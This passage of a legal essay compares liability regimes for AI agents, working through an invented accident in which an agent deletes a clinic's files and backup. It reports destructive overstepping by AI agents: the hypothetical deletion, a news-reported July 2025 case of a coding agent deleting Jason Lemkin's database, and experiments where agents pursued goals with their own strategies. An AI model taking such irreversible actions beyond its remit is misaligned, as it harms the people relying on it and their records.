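*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* raises two objections to applying employer liability to AI systems. American agency law requires a relationship between two persons, and software is not a person. An employer may also have too little control over a system whose actions nobody can foresee. A third difficulty is that an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and calling a program careless is odd.

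Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents do not have intentions as people do, so a rule that depends on intention could let the companies using them escape liability. They propose that courts instead apply objective standards to the conduct and hold the people and organisations that use AI responsible. If an agent did a records clerk's job, a jury would ask what a careful clerk would have done, without having to decide whether the program was careless. A company could not lower the standard by replacing the clerk with software.

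*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a different view of intention but reaches a similar conclusion about who pays. It cites experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed their own strategies, and it proposes a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The law would still attribute the conduct to people and firms. The difference hardly matters in the clinic's case, because negligence does not require intention, but it would matter in a fraud claim.

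Courts may not need a single analogy for all AI agents. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes asking who did the planning. If a person planned the work and the system carried out a bounded step, the system was a tool, and ordinary product law covers any defect in it. If the system planned for itself over a long task, the relationship is closer to hiring an independent contractor, and the developer may be the right defendant. The clinic's accident fits neither category well, since the company chose the goal and the agent chose the method. The proposal also requires good records of the interaction, and *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability serves victims better without them.

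### Product, carrier, animal or explosive

The product comparison has the strongest support in recent legislation. Europe's new directive adopts it, and the AI LEAD Act would do so in the United States. Traynor's reasons from 1944 apply, since the developer can change the design for every customer and spread the cost of accidents. The patient would have trouble proving, as Helen Payne did in the factory robot case, what was wrong with the design and that a better one would have prevented the harm. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, went beyond the design tests and argued for strict liability backed by compulsory insurance. Gifford notes Vladeck's view that the only practical way to prove a defect in a driverless car is to infer it from the accident, as courts do under *res ipsa loquitur*.

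In the invented accident, only the carrier comparison helps the clinic recover most of its own loss. Lior's examples of rival analogies do not include it, although elevator riders did well with it. The argument for it is that the clinic entrusted something valuable to a system it could not inspect. The objection is the one Cullen raised about elevators and boilers in 1901, that a carrier's duty would fall on every small business that ran an agent, whatever the task. The patient would also have trouble using the comparison, having trusted the clinic and never dealt with the company. Cullen required ordinary care and allowed negligence to be inferred from the accident, and that rule would probably suit agents too.

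Judge Powell rejected the comparison of cars to animals because a car needs a driver to do any harm. That reasoning does not hold for an agent that runs overnight. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares a user who releases an agent to someone who lets a wild animal loose, and suggests a statute modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971. Under that Act, the keeper of a dangerous species is strictly liable. For other animals, liability depends on whether the keeper knew of that particular animal's dangerous traits.

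*The AI Criminal Mastermind* acknowledges the main problem, which is that a user can hardly know an agent is dangerous if agents misbehave randomly and rarely. The clinic's case would therefore depend on whether the court applied the old rule for bears or the one for dogs. Under the bear rule, the patient wins without proving that anyone was careless. Under the dog rule, the patient must show that the company knew agents of this kind sometimes delete the wrong things. That became easier to show after July 2025, when news outlets reported that a coding agent had deleted Jason Lemkin's database.

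Gabriel Weil, a law professor, defends the strictest comparison, which is to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, for which American law already imposes strict liability. Under the current Restatement, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argued in 2024 that ordinary liability does too little about the risks of advanced AI because it requires provable negligence and rarely allows punitive damages. He wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability, make punitive damages easier to obtain, and require developers to carry insurance.

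Common use makes it difficult to apply strict liability to AI agents. Most American courts stopped treating flying as ultra-hazardous once it became safe and ordinary, and office software is more ordinary than flying was. Supporters of strict liability can reply that the relevant activity is training and releasing the most powerful models, which only a few companies do. That reply does not help the clinic's patient much, because losing a clinic's files is probably not what makes a powerful model dangerous. As the mink farm case showed, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity dangerous.

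### Where agents break the pattern

Each of the older machines was a physical object in one place, but a developer can run thousands of copies of the same agent, and one bad update could affect all of them within hours. If an update caused the invented accident at 1,000 clinics, the loss would be $900 million. Insurers can cover car crashes because most happen independently, but these accidents would share a cause. A modern court might feel the same pressure to limit liability that Judge Hunt felt over the spreading fire in Syracuse.

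Copies also make it hard to tell which agent caused the harm and for whom it was acting. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes a "thin" identity, which connects an agent to the person responsible for it, from a "thick" one, which marks the agent as a distinct, lasting unit. It proposes giving agents both by having them act through special companies called A-corps. It argues that suing the human owner deters nothing if the owner had no practical way to prevent the harm.

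The drawback of an A-corp is its limited liability. If the A-corp in the clinic's case held only $100,000, the patient could collect no more than that unless a court made the owners pay the rest. *How to Count AIs* replies that courts can already hold owners liable in some circumstances, and that legislatures could make them fully liable if experience showed that this was needed.

Legal personhood for the agent itself has the same weakness and offers less protection. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Each acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, punish or replace. An AI agent may act with no such person behind it, so Rajagopalan argues that enforcement is what matters, and that personhood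 is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

The clinic bears its remaining $150,000 loss in five of the six rows because the loss is purely financial and the contract limits what the clinic can claim. Many agent mistakes, such as a wrong payment or a lost database, will also cause purely financial losses. Gifford's model is based on personal injuries and does not cover such losses. Epstein's distinction is more useful here. He would apply a uniform strict rule between strangers but thinks no uniform rule is possible between parties who had agreed to deal with each other. For most business users, the contract will probably matter more than any analogy. The patient, however, signed nothing with the company and so needs a rule from the courts.

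The accident also involves at least three firms, and more if another company hosted the files. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests treating the agent as if it had agency, only to trace fault, and drawing a graph of how each firm contributed. This could help a court divide the damages, but the patient would have to wait while the firms disputed the graph.

Epstein instead proposes that every driverless car carry an identifier naming one solvent party, who would pay an injured outsider and then recover from others up the supply chain. New York did something similar in 1961, when an elevator company had to reimburse the building's owner. Recovery is not automatic, as Litton found when it tried to make Ford pay. AI agents also carry no such identifier, so someone would first have to require one.

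Finally, agents can do things their makers did not foresee. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, expected this to strain tort law's foreseeability requirement. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because the exact path to the harm was new, complex or obscure. On that view, the clinic's case should be easy, because anyone who gives software the power to delete can foresee that it may delete the wrong thing, even if nobody could have predicted the steps that led the agent to the backup. A case would be harder if the type of harm was also unexpected, as it was at the mink farm.
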